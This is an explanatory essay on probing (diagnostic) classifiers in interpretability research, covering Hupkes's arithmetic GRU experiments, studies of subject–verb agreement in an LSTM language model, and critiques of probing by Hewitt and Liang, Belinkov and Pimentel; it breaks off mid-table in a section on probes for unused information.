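# Dieuwke Hupkes on what probing classifiers can and cannot show

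## What a diagnostic classifier is, and the arithmetic experiment that introduced it

Dieuwke Hupkes is a computational linguist who studies how neural networks process grammar and hierarchical structure, and Meta AI's page *Dieuwke Hupkes* lists her as a research scientist in Paris. In 2016, while a doctoral student at the University of Amsterdam, she and two co-authors introduced the diagnostic classifier, a small model trained to predict a chosen property from a neural network's internal states. Most people in the field now call it a probing classifier, or a probe. If a probe can predict from a network's internal state that the subject of a sentence is plural, it is still hard to say whether the network's own output depends on that information or the probe has only found a trace of it.

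### Reading a hidden state

A recurrent neural network reads a sentence one word at a time. After each word it holds a list of numbers, called activations, and this list is its hidden state. In the simplest design the new state *h*ₜ depends on the current word *x*ₜ (itself a short list of numbers) and on the previous state:

*h*ₜ = tanh(*W x*ₜ + *U h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*)

Training adjusts *W*, *U* and *b*, and tanh keeps each result between −1 and 1. Whatever the network retains about earlier words has to pass through *h*ₜ₋₁. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) adds gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1, recomputed at every word, that control how much of the old state is kept.

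Nobody assigns a meaning to any of the activations. Before 2016 researchers mostly plotted them and looked for patterns, which works when one unit tracks one thing and fails when several units carry the information together. A diagnostic classifier takes in the whole state at once. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the network on its own task, then freeze its parameters.
2. Choose a property and write down the value it should have after each word of each sentence.
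3. Run the sentences through the frozen network and save the hidden state after each word.
4. Train the classifier to predict the value from the hidden state, and score it on sentences left out of its training.

A linear diagnostic classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and returns the sum. For a yes-or-no property, it instead checks which side of a threshold the sum falls on.

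In her dissertation, *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing*, Hupkes (2020) names five other groups that independently proposed techniques similar to the diagnostic classifier at about the same time. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) traces it a little further back, to two 2015 papers that trained classifiers on fixed word vectors, and notes that Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed the same method for computer vision in 2016.

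### Two ways to do a sum

The Amsterdam version was distinctive in testing hypotheses about which procedure a network follows, step by step. This required a task where every intermediate step has a definite value, so Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema (2016) used arithmetic in *Diagnostic Classifiers*. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) extended the study in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, and the journal version appeared in 2018.

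The "sentences" are fully bracketed sums over the whole numbers from −10 to 10, with plus and minus as the only operators. Numbers, operators and brackets all count as words, so a sum with nine numbers is 33 words long. The network receives the words one by one and gives the answer at the end. It had 15 hidden units, and a linear output layer read the answer from the last hidden state. The authors trained 20 GRUs on sums with one, two, four, five and seven numbers, using 3,000 sums of each length. Most also processed sums of three, six, eight and nine numbers reasonably well, with errors that grew slowly with length, and the authors chose the best network for closer analysis.

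They wrote out two procedures that such a network might follow. One, the recursive strategy, calculates the value of each bracket separately. At an opening bracket, it puts the result so far and the operator still to be applied on a stack (a store where the last item added is the first removed) and starts again from zero. At a closing bracket, it takes both off the stack and uses the operator to combine the earlier result with the bracket's value.

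The cumulative strategy, which the 2016 paper calls incremental, keeps one running total for the whole expression and adds or subtracts each number as soon as it arrives. It must therefore track whether it is currently adding or subtracting, which the paper calls the mode. A minus sign flips the mode and a plus sign leaves it unchanged. At an opening bracket, the strategy stores the current mode on a stack, and it restores that mode at the matching closing bracket.

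Here are both procedures on the sum (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)):

| Word read | ( | 5 | − | ( | ( | 2 | − | 3 | ) | + | 7 | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive: current result | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 6 | −1 | −1 |
| Cumulative: running total | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Cumulative: mode | + | + | − | − | − | − | + | + | − | − | − | − | + |

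Both strategies arrive at −1, but they hold different numbers after the word "3". The recursive strategy holds −1, the value of the innermost bracket, while the cumulative strategy holds 6, because the minus in front of the outer bracket turns the inner minus into a plus, giving 5 − 2 + 3. Networks that follow different strategies should therefore have different numbers in their hidden states at that point.

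### What the classifiers found

Hupkes and colleagues trained one linear classifier for each row of the table. Across 5,000 sums with nine numbers, the predicted running total correlated with the true one at 0.95, while the correlation for the recursive result was 0.52. The classifier for the mode had an accuracy of 0.98 to 1.0 on sums of up to five numbers and 0.93 on sums of nine. They concluded that a fully recursive strategy was unlikely and that the GRU roughly approximates the cumulative one. The match is only rough because the predicted totals drifted at every word, whereas the strategy's total stays the same until the next number comes in. The network seems to incorporate each number more gradually than the pseudo-code does.

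A larger misfit was that the classifiers for the cumulative strategy did very well on left-branching sums but poorly on right-branching ones. In a left-branching sum, such as (((3 − 1) − 4) − 2), all the brackets open at the start, while in a right-branching sum, such as (3 − (1 − (4 − 2))), they all close at the end.

Veldhoen and colleagues counted this low score first for the hypothesis and later against it, which shows how much interpretation goes into these results. In the 2016 paper they called it consistent with what one would assume about large stacks, since a network can process left-branching sums locally, while right-branching ones put more on the stack. In the 2018 paper they called it inconsistent with the cumulative strategy. The pseudo-code supports the second reading, because every closing bracket in a right-branching sum comes after the last number, so the strategy never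 needs to retrieve anything from its stack. In a left-branching sum, it consults the stack after every bracket.

The good fit on left-branching sums also does not help decide between the two strategies. Running the pseudo-code shows that both hold the same value after every word of a fully left-branching sum. Evidence favouring the cumulative strategy has to come from sums with at least some brackets on the right, where its fit gets worse.

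In her dissertation, Hupkes tried to repair the hypothesis. She considered both the original full stack, which stores the mode at every opening bracket, and a shortcut that uses the stack only when a minus sign precedes the bracket. Under the shortcut, the stack stays empty for most left-branching sums, which would explain why the network handles them easily. The shortcut also requires the network to track whether it is inside a bracket that follows a minus. Hupkes trained new classifiers to predict this and the number of closing brackets left before the network is outside all such brackets. Both worked very well for virtually all the trained networks, which she took to confirm that the network had learned the shortcut.

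"Confirmation" seems too strong, because the new classifiers' results are consistent with the shortcut but don't rule out a full stack. By the pseudo-code, a full stack contains a stored minus exactly when the network is inside a bracket of this kind, so a network with a full stack would have the information too.

In a follow-up on the same feature, the classifier's large weights were spread over several hidden units, which suggested that the units encode the feature together. Hupkes then set all the weights but one to zero, for each unit in turn. In both the best GRU and the best LSTM (another gated recurrent network), a single unit predicted the feature almost perfectly without the others. A classifier's weights are evidently a poor guide to which units matter. Hupkes offered several possible explanations for the result, including leftovers from earlier stages of training and redundancy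 that makes the network robust, but did not settle on one.

### What a high or a low score supports

Hupkes and colleagues wrote that high accuracy from the classifier "indicates that the hypothesised information is indeed computed by the network", and that low accuracy suggests the hidden state does not represent that information.

The inference from a low score is easier to fault. A linear classifier can only add up weighted activations, so a low score shows that the information is not linearly readable, but it may still be there. Suppose one hidden unit is on when the mode at the last opening bracket was minus, and another is on when the operator since then is a minus sign. The network should now subtract if exactly one of the two units is on. The two units fully determine the mode, but no weighted sum with a threshold gets all four combinations right, so a linear probe would fail. The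 case against the recursive strategy rests partly on a low score of this sort. Hupkes and her colleagues defended the linear probe, at least for the hidden state, on the grounds that the network's own output layer is linear and reads directly from that state, so it is reasonable to expect the network's results to be linearly readable too. That is a decent argument for the final answer but a weaker one for intermediate values, which the network only needs to pass on to its next step.

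An even simpler explanation for the poor scores on right-branching sums is that the GRU itself made much larger errors on them. When a network gets a sum wrong, its hidden state may well not contain the correct running total in any form.

A high score has a different weakness, because the classifier may have computed the answer itself. In 2016, Hupkes and her co-authors chose a linear model because it should only read out what is present, without carrying out complex computations of its own. Their 2018 paper discussed the problem for gates. A gate's value affects the network only after a multiplication and a nonlinear step, so a classifier for gates should perhaps be more complex. But they warned that a complex classifier might be one that "infers features that are not actually used by the network". Their networks turned each word into just two numbers and spread these over 15 units, and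 a flexible enough classifier might reconstruct many different features from that. A researcher therefore can't tell from accuracy alone whether a simple probe has missed information that is present, or whether a complex one has produced information that the network never computed.

Even a linear probe can use information that the network was never trained to extract. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes trained on networks with randomised weights still recovered a significant amount of information. This is possible because a random network also mixes the incoming words into its state, which therefore retains some information about them.

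The comparison of two hypotheses is the best part of the arithmetic study, because a correlation of 0.95 is hard to interpret alone. Both result classifiers were linear and worked from the same hidden states on the same sums, so both had access to whatever a linear model can pick up by itself and whatever traces the words leave in any state. The gap between 0.95 and 0.52 is therefore better evidence about the network than either figure. Some correlation was bound to appear for the recursive strategy, because the two strategies agree at the end of every sum and along any left-branching stretch at its start. Someone who had tested only that strategy might have reported the 0.52 as partial support for it. In her dissertation, Hupkes recommends comparing hypotheses when it is difficult to tell whether the network or the classifier did the computing.

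One weakness of the comparison is that the two targets may not be equally easy to predict. A running total is a sum of signed numbers, which suits a linear model, while the recursive result resets to zero at every opening bracket. That difference could explain part of the gap. Running the same two classifiers on a network with random weights would have shown how much, but neither paper reports doing so. A comparison can also rank only the hypotheses that someone thought of, as the later search for a better version of the cumulative strategy shows.

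Information is encoded in a hidden state if a classifier can predict it from that state, and used if the network's output depends on it. A diagnostic classifier cannot show that the network uses the information it encodes because, as Belinkov points out, the classifier is trained in a separate step that does not involve the network's original task. The GRU provides an example. When Hupkes and colleagues plotted its activations, two of the 15 units changed sharply each time the mode switched between adding and subtracting. One had a clear negative weight in the output layer, while the other hardly contributed to the answer directly, though it might have affected later states. A probe could have read the mode from either unit. Finding out which one the network relies on would require changing the activation and checking whether the answer changes, which the arithmetic study did not do.

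## Singular and plural in a language model: from reading a state to changing it

In 2018 Hupkes and four co-authors changed the activations of a network trained on English text and checked what happened to its output. They studied grammatical number. A present-tense English verb has to match its subject in number, so "the dog chases the cat" is correct and "the dog chase the cat" is not. This holds even when other nouns come between the subject and the verb. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because "keys" is, although the noun closest to the verb is singular. A noun such as "cabinet", which stands between subject and verb and differs from the subject in number, is called an agreement attractor.

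### The network and the test

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, turned agreement into a test for neural networks. A researcher runs the network on a sentence up to the verb and checks whether the correct form gets a higher probability than the form with the wrong number. Linzen and colleagues concluded that learning to predict the next word was not enough to master long-distance agreement. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, got much better results from a more carefully tuned network and released it. All three studies of agreement in Hupkes's dissertation use that network.

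It is a language model: after each word, it outputs a probability for every word in a 50,000-word vocabulary to come next. It is also an LSTM, with two layers of 650 units each, and it learned from about 80 million words of Wikipedia. Each unit has a memory cell *c* as well as an activation *h*:

*c*ₜ = *f*ₜ *c*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ *c̃*ₜ

*h*ₜ = *o*ₜ tanh(*c*ₜ)

Here *c̃*ₜ is new content, computed from the current word and the previous hidden state. The forget gate *f* sets how much old content the cell keeps, the input gate *i* sets how much new content enters, and the output gate *o* sets how much of the cell reaches the hidden state. A unit can keep information for many words if its forget gate stays near 1 and its input gate near 0.

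The English test set has 41 sentences from a corpus, with at least three words between the two words that have to agree. Each has nine nonsense versions, in which random words of the same grammatical type replace the content words. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" becomes "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". With these versions, a model can't use meaning to choose the right form, for instance by having learned that "bark" goes with dogs rather than neighbourhoods.

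Gulordava and colleagues reported 81.0% accuracy on the original sentences and 74.1% on the nonsense ones. Always picking the more frequent verb form gets 65.9% and 42.5%. When Hupkes's group reran the test, they got 78.1% and 70.7%, and could not explain why their scores were lower. A likely reason is that the published figures are averages over five networks, whose scores differed by a couple of points, while the rerun used only one.

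### Reading number from the states

In *Under the Hood* (2018), Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues trained ten diagnostic classifiers to predict whether the main verb should be singular or plural, one each for the hidden state, memory cell and three gates of each layer. They trained them on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences with five words between subject and verb. Hupkes says that she and Willem Zuidema designed the experiments, and three master's students (Mario Giulianelli, Jack Harding and Florian Mohnert) ran them.

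The team tested the classifiers separately on sentences where the network had preferred the correct verb and sentences where it had preferred the wrong one. The classifier for the second layer's memory cell had an average accuracy across sentence positions of 0.91 on the first group and 0.65 on the second. The classifier for the first layer's memory cell averaged 0.76 and 0.58.

Hupkes suggests in a footnote that this gap is a sign that the network uses the information the classifiers read. The gap is some evidence for this, but it is only a correlation, because some sentences may be hard for both the classifier and the network. A rare noun, for example, could leave a weak signal for the classifier and also disrupt the network in some other way.

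The team next examined how the network stores number over the course of a sentence. They trained a separate classifier for each position from subject to verb, then tested every classifier at every position. In all these sentences, the attractor was the third word after the subject and the verb was the sixth. If a classifier trained at one position also works at another, the network probably stores number in a similar form at both.

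On sentences that the network got right, classifiers trained between the subject and the verb worked well at one another's positions, but those trained at the subject or the verb did not transfer well. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that the network has a short-lived code for number around the subject and a more stable one for carrying it to the verb. Someone who trained a classifier only at the subject and tested it mid-sentence might have wrongly concluded from its low score that the network had forgotten the number.

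On sentences that the network got wrong, the classifiers were less accurate at the subject and the word after it, before the attractor had appeared, so the attractor can't be the whole cause of the errors. After the attractor, accuracy fell below chance. A classifier that is reliably below chance on a choice between two options is still using information from the states, most likely the attractor's number, so the paper seems wrong to conclude that the states no longer contained any information about number.

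### Pushing a state toward the right answer

Since the errors seemed to start at the subject, the team intervened there. They trained four classifiers, one for the hidden state and one for the memory cell of each layer. They ran the network on a test sentence, stopped it just after the subject, and calculated each classifier's error against the correct answer. They then computed the gradient, which gives how much the error changes when each activation changes slightly. They moved the activations in the direction that reduces the error, with a step size of 0.5, and let the network process the rest of the sentence.

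The paper does not write out a formula, but the update for a standard logistic classifier illustrates the idea. Such a classifier turns its weighted sum into a probability *p* that the verb is plural:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Let *y* be 1 if the correct verb is plural and 0 if it is singular. With the usual error function for such classifiers (cross-entropy), the new state is

*h*′ = *h* + 0.5 (*y* − *p*) *w*

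For a state with two activations, *h* = (−0.4, 0.6), weights *w* = (1, −1) and *b* = 0, the weighted sum is −1, so *p* is 0.27 and the classifier predicts a singular verb. If the correct verb is plural, the update adds 0.5 × 0.73 × (1, −1) and gives *h*′ = (−0.03, 0.23). This raises *p* to 0.43, which is closer to plural, but the classifier still predicts a singular verb. If *p* had started at 0.95, the state would hardly have moved.

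The update moves the state only in the direction of the classifier's weights. If the rest of the network did not use that direction, the update should have no systematic effect on the verb.

The paper gives one worked example, "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests":

| | issued | in | 2003 | suggests | suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the push | −8.472 | −1.243 | −3.951 | −5.753 | −5.698 |
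| With the push | −8.472 | −1.268 | −3.970 | −5.691 | −6.436 |

The paper labels these numbers perplexities (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text), but perplexities can't be negative, so they must be log-probabilities, where a value closer to zero means a more likely word. Without the push, the wrong form "suggest" is slightly more likely than "suggests". With it, "suggests" is about twice as likely as "suggest", assuming natural logarithms, almost entirely because the probability of "suggest" halves. The probabilities of the words in between barely change.

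Over the whole test set, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original sentences (from 32 to 35 correct out of 41) and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense ones (from 261 to 279 out of 369). The paper calls this a very large effect. The result on the nonsense sentences is more reliable, although all 369 are variations on only 41 structures.

These gains don't make the network better at agreement in practice, because the experimenter has to supply the right answer for every sentence. Even with that help, the network made agreement errors on 6 original and 90 nonsense sentences. The step may have been too small, or the network may also get grammatical number from somewhere the four classifiers did not reach.

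The experiment is more convincing as a test of whether the network uses what the classifiers found. The network was already right on most sentences, so arbitrary changes should have spoiled more answers than they corrected. The team also checked that the push did not noticeably change how well the network predicted ordinary text. Hupkes later used this result in her dissertation to answer the worry that a probe finds things the network never uses.

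However, the paper does not report two obvious controls. The first is a random push of equal size, which would have shown how much the classifier's direction matters. The second is a push toward the wrong number, which should produce errors if the direction controls the verb. The researchers could have tried this on the 293 sentences the network already got right, a much larger sample than the 117 it got wrong.

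Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, ran an experiment of this kind on BERT, a network that fills in missing words. They used linear classifiers to find eight directions that encode the subject's number, then pushed the states in one layer far to the opposite side. BERT chose the correct verb 91.7% of the time before the push and the wrong one 84.6% of the time after it. When they applied the push to words other than nouns and verbs, it did not affect BERT's predictions, but a push along eight random directions made its perplexity about 53 times as high. This is much stronger evidence than three extra sentences, but it comes from a different network and a much bigger push.

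### Switching off single units

The intervention with classifiers does not show which units the network uses to track number. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) investigated this in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* by ablating units in the same network from Gulordava and colleagues. Hupkes, one of the six authors, took part in the weekly meetings and ran several experiments, but in her dissertation she credits many of the analyses to Yair Lakretz.

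They switched off each of the 1,300 units in turn by fixing its activation at zero, then reran the agreement test. They used simple sentences in which they could vary each noun separately, with 600 sentences for each combination. Only two units, both in the second layer, consistently brought accuracy down to around chance on the harder combinations when switched off. The table shows the results for one sentence type, with a dash where accuracy fell by less than ten points.

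| Example | Intact network | Without unit 988 | Without unit 776 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2% | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | 54.2% | – |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | – | 48.0% |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | – | 78.3% |

Unit 988 matters only for singular subjects and unit 776 only for plural ones because of how their gates behave. When a singular subject arrives, unit 988's input gate opens and its cell stores a strongly negative value. The input gate then stays nearly closed and the forget gate stays open until the verb. After a plural subject, the input gate stays shut, so the cell holds little and setting the unit to zero has little effect. Unit 776 does the reverse.

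Ablating either unit made little difference when the verb came directly after the subject or with only one or two adverbs in between. The network must store grammatical number somewhere else too, and ablating one unit at a time is a poor way to find out where. If ten units carry the same information, the other nine can make up for the loss of any one, so each looks unimportant when tested alone. Testing every group soon becomes impossible as the groups get larger, because 1,300 units form 844,350 pairs and more than 10²⁴ groups of ten.

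Lakretz and colleagues therefore went back to a classifier, training a linear model to read the subject's number from all units except 776 and 988. It gave the right number at the subject, but after the second noun it consistently gave that noun's number instead. The team then picked out ten units that seem to track the most recent noun. Switching off all ten together lowered accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than switching off random groups of ten (they tried 1,000). The 2018 intervention lacked this kind of random control. The two methods work well together here because the classifier narrows down the candidates and the ablation tests whether they matter.

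They used the same combination to look for units that track sentence structure. One of these, unit 1150, is active from the subject to the verb and drops off right after it. Its unusually strong connections to units 776 and 988 push those units' forget gates open and their input gates closed, which protects the stored number from intervening nouns.

Hupkes confirmed in her dissertation that, in sentences like those in the table, units 776 and 988 almost always held the right number even when the network went on to choose the wrong verb. A probe on these units would have scored almost perfectly on sentences that the network got wrong. Information that matters to the output can therefore be present and correct but fail to determine it, perhaps because the units that track the latest noun override it. On more varied Wikipedia sentences, Hupkes did find that the two units behaved differently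 for right and wrong answers, which fits better with the 2018 finding that errors begin at the subject. The network probably makes both kinds of mistakes.

Research on this question has since moved to transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found that 18 neurons and one attention head (a component that moves information between words) carry most of the agreement signal in the 16-layer model pythia-1b. They replaced activations with their average and also swapped in values from a matching sentence whose subject had the opposite number.

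### Singular as the default

A classifier for number treats singular and plural as two equal labels, but the network doesn't treat them equally. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes showed this in *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) with generalised contextual decomposition, a method that needs no classifier and that Jaap Jumelet had the idea of applying to language models. It splits every activation into a part that comes from a chosen word and a part that comes from everything else, and follows both through the network to the output. Gates mix the two parts, so the researcher has to decide which mixtures count toward the chosen word, and the contributions are approximate. When Jumelet and colleagues kept only the subject's part, accuracy on sentences like "the boys near the car greet" rose from 92.0% to 100%, while on "the boy near the car greets" it fell from 99.2% to 93.0%. When they kept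 nothing from the words, only what came from the network's starting state and the constants in its gates, the network chose the correct verb for at least 98.8% of singular subjects and at most 7% of plural ones. Singular is evidently the default, and a plural verb needs evidence from a plural noun. That fits the "suggests" example, where the push toward singular worked mainly by making the plural verb less likely. Simple frequency doesn't explain the default, because the plural forms of the test verbs were over five times as common in the training text. Yao and colleagues found a similar preference in the models they studied, which always chose the singular verb early in training, before they had learned agreement.

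## Hupkes, Hewitt and Liang, and Belinkov on the limits of probing

A year after Hupkes and her co-authors adjusted a network's states toward the right verb, Hewitt and Liang (2019) at Stanford raised a different doubt about probes, which was that a high score may come partly from the classifier itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, they proposed measuring how much by training the same kind of classifier on meaningless labels.

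### Random labels

In part-of-speech tagging, a probe has to give every word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned one of the 45 tags to each distinct word in the vocabulary. If "dog" was assigned the adverb tag, it counted as an adverb in every sentence. Because the tags are random, grammar doesn't help the probe. It has to identify the word from the state and recall that word's tag, so it can only do well on words that were in its training data.

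Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, an LSTM language model that reads text in both directions. In a second task, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically (for a subject, its verb). The control for this task gives each word type one of three rules at random: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. These are the results for ELMo's first layer, where a bilinear probe is the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words:

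| Task and probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, two hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| Grammatical parent, bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Grammatical parent, one hidden layer | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |
| Grammatical parent, two hidden layers | 93.9% | 92.0% | 1.9 |

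The linear tagging probe had a selectivity of 26.0, which is its accuracy on real tags (97.2) minus its accuracy on random tags (71.2). Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raised accuracy by a tenth of a point on real tags and by more than 21 points on random ones. On the second task, the probe with one hidden layer scored slightly higher on random labels than on real syntax. Cutting the tagging probe's hidden layer to ten units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only a tenth of a point. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity.

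High selectivity means that memorising words can't easily explain the score, so the probe is probably using some regularity in the states, but the network may not have learned that regularity. When Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through an untrained LSTM, the linear probe still reached 96.3% accuracy and a selectivity of 20.6.

Low selectivity means that the probe could have got its score by memorising, but it is not evidence that the states lack the property. The linear probe and the probe with a hidden layer used the same states, and the linear probe shows that part of speech can be read from them.

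### What Hupkes replied

In her dissertation, just before the agreement intervention, Hupkes accepts that control tasks can expose unreliable probing experiments. But she objects that high accuracy on a control task shows only that a classifier could have inferred the information itself, not that it did. By contrast, she considers changing the network's behaviour through the classifier "a clear demonstration" that what the classifier learned plays a causal part in that behaviour.

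Her objection is right, though her description of control tasks is slightly inaccurate. She says they ask a classifier to predict information that the network is known not to represent, for instance because it is random. That is true of the labels, but each label depends on the word, and the classifier has to get the word from the network's state. Control accuracy therefore measures the state as well as the classifier. With the same linear probe, it falls from 71.2% on ELMo's first layer to 65.2% on its second, probably because the second layer makes individual words harder to identify. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the control on similar grounds. Its prompt-based probe got 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

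Hupkes also treats high control accuracy as the warning sign, whereas Hewitt and Liang look at the gap between control accuracy and accuracy on the real task. By her wording, even their linear probe might look suspect, because its control accuracy is 71.2%.

A control task estimates what the classifier can learn, and an intervention tests whether the network uses what the classifier found. The network may therefore rely on what a probe with low selectivity found, or ignore what a very selective probe found. Hewitt and Liang asked whether a representation encodes linguistic structure or the probe has merely learned the task, and did not claim to measure what the network uses.

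A successful intervention is also evidence that the classifier did more than memorise its training sentences. If it had only memorised them, pushing a state along the classifier's weights should not systematically produce the right verb in new sentences. But the intervention can't show how much of a 0.91 accuracy comes from the network and how much from the classifier, and when it fails, the push may have been too weak. Ideally a researcher would do both.

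However, Hupkes could not easily have run Hewitt and Liang's control on her agreement data, because the control gives each word one fixed label. Her classifiers predicted the main verb's number from the state after every word, so "the" is labelled singular in one sentence and plural in another.

Giulianelli and colleagues published the intervention in August 2018, more than a year before Hewitt and Liang's paper, so Hupkes and her colleagues did not devise it as an answer to control tasks, although the dissertation's order of presentation can suggest that they did. In their abstract they already claimed to demonstrate the "causal role" of the representations they found. They described the experiment under the heading "Improving the Language Model Using Diagnostic Classifiers" and presented it partly as a way to make networks perform better. In the dissertation, Hupkes recasts it as a test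 of whether a classifier is reliable. That purpose suits the experiment better, since the improvement depended on an experimenter who already knew the answer.

### The limits listed in the dissertation

In her closing chapter, Hupkes calls diagnostic classification powerful and versatile, but says it can only test hypotheses the researcher already has, so it is no use for open-ended exploration. Hypotheses that only a complicated classifier can test are also a problem, for the reason she and her co-authors gave in the 2018 arithmetic paper. Comparing rival hypotheses may help with this, and she adds in a footnote that control tasks can calibrate the accuracy.

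Her last limit concerns whether a model uses the information a probe finds, and her position on this had changed. The arithmetic paper had treated linear classifiers as the safe choice, but in the dissertation she writes that a causal link may be difficult to establish "even for very simple diagnostic classifiers". She recommends confirming results with a different technique, either an intervention or, if the classifier points to particular units, ablation.

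In the same chapter, Hupkes still says that low accuracy indicates that the information is absent, which is hard to reconcile with her own remark that a network may hold information in a non-linear form.

Hupkes then compares her three techniques on faithfulness (whether the result reflects what the network really does), the compute they need, and informativeness. Diagnostic classifiers need little compute, but their faithfulness is hard to establish. Ablation tests the network's behaviour directly but generally fails when many units contribute to the same function. Contextual decomposition follows information through the network, but she says it is hard to estimate how much its approximations and the researcher's choices affect the results. None of the three does well on every criterion, which is a good reason to combine them.

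### Belinkov's review

Belinkov's review first appeared in February 2021, and the journal version followed in 2022. He agrees with Hupkes that probing needs a property chosen in advance, that a good score doesn't establish use and that interventions can help. He goes further on what a score depends on, which he writes as

PERF(*g*, *f*, *D*ₒ, *D*ₚ)

where *g* is the probe, *f* the network, *D*ₒ the data that trained the network and *D*ₚ the data for training and testing the probe. Hupkes's list is mostly about *g* and its relation to *f*. Belinkov points out that the datasets matter too. Researchers often compare networks that learned from different texts, and then they can't tell whether a difference in probing scores comes from the architecture or from the texts. Few studies had looked at how the size and make-up of the probing data affect results.

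He also argues that an accuracy of 87.8% means little without a lower bound, such as a probe on a randomised network, and an upper bound, such as a model trained to predict the property directly from the text. He recommends control tasks for properties of single words, but says it is less clear how to apply them to properties of whole sentences, a problem that affects Hupkes's agreement data. He adds that because probing tests predefined properties, researchers depend on existing annotated datasets, often limited to English, and may be biased toward properties they already expect to matter.

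Belinkov made a small revision that bears on Hupkes's reply to Hewitt and Liang. The first version said that the low selectivity of non-linear probes indicates that their high accuracy "comes from" memorisation. The journal version changed this to "may come from", which reflects the distinction Hupkes had drawn between what could have happened and what did.

Belinkov says that early work largely assumed that networks use what probes find, and he quotes the 2018 arithmetic paper as an example of inferring a network's method from a probe's success. He treats the study by Giulianelli and colleagues as part of the remedy and reports their conclusion that probes can identify features the network uses. He contrasts this with a 2021 study by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, who repeatedly trained linear probes and removed what the probes found from the network's states. Removing properties that probes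 could read very well did not always do much harm to the network's word predictions. Belinkov calls this conclusion contrary to that of Giulianelli and colleagues, but the two are compatible, because probes can find information the network uses without always doing so. Overall word prediction is also an insensitive measure of use. The intervention by Giulianelli and colleagues hardly changed it either, even though it changed which verb the network preferred.

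### The case for stronger probes

Hupkes, Hewitt and Liang all worry about probes that are too powerful. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex. They define the aim of probing as measuring how much information the state *R* carries about the property *T*:

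*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the state, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is what remains afterwards. Nobody can compute the second term exactly, but a probe's average error on it (its cross-entropy, *H*_q) is never smaller than the true value. This gives a lower bound:

*I*(*T*; *R*) ≥ *H*(*T*) − *H*_q(*T* | *R*)

A better probe has a smaller error, which brings the bound closer to the true value. For English parts of speech, the uncertainty is 3.61 bits and Pimentel and colleagues' probe on BERT leaves 0.23, so the states carry at least 3.38 bits. On this view, Hewitt and Liang draw a false dichotomy between a representation that encodes structure and a probe that learned the task, because a probe can only learn the task from information in the representation. Pimentel and colleagues also object that selectivity favours probes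 that memorise badly, although knowing a language partly means memorising words.

Pimentel and colleagues argue that if every sentence produces a different set of states, someone could in principle recover the sentence from them, so the states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The proof doesn't depend on training, so it would also hold for a random network. This is a problem for defenders of probing, because we would learn about language from a perfect probe but nothing about the network. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and suggest that researchers instead study how easily information can be extracted, which brings back a reason to use simple probes.

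They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. BERT gave a higher estimate for parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations it did better in all eleven, but by at most 12%. In practice, their approach differs less from Hewitt and Liang's than the rhetoric suggests. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) showed in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent as controls.

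Hupkes's distinction between the information a network encodes and the information it uses holds up well against this argument. If the states encode everything in the sentence, we learn nothing new by finding a property in them, and we still have to find out which of that information the network uses.

### Information the network doesn't need

A more direct way to test whether probes find properties that a network doesn't use is to train the network on a task where a property can't help, then probe for that property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, did this with natural language inference, in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. From a large dataset they selected the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Since the tense never varies,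 it can't help a network choose an answer. They built similar sets with only singular subjects and only singular objects, and trained comparison networks on the same number of ordinary pairs.

The probes hardly noticed the difference. For an LSTM that averages its states over the sentence, they scored:

| Property probed | Ordinary training pairs | Property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
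| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% |
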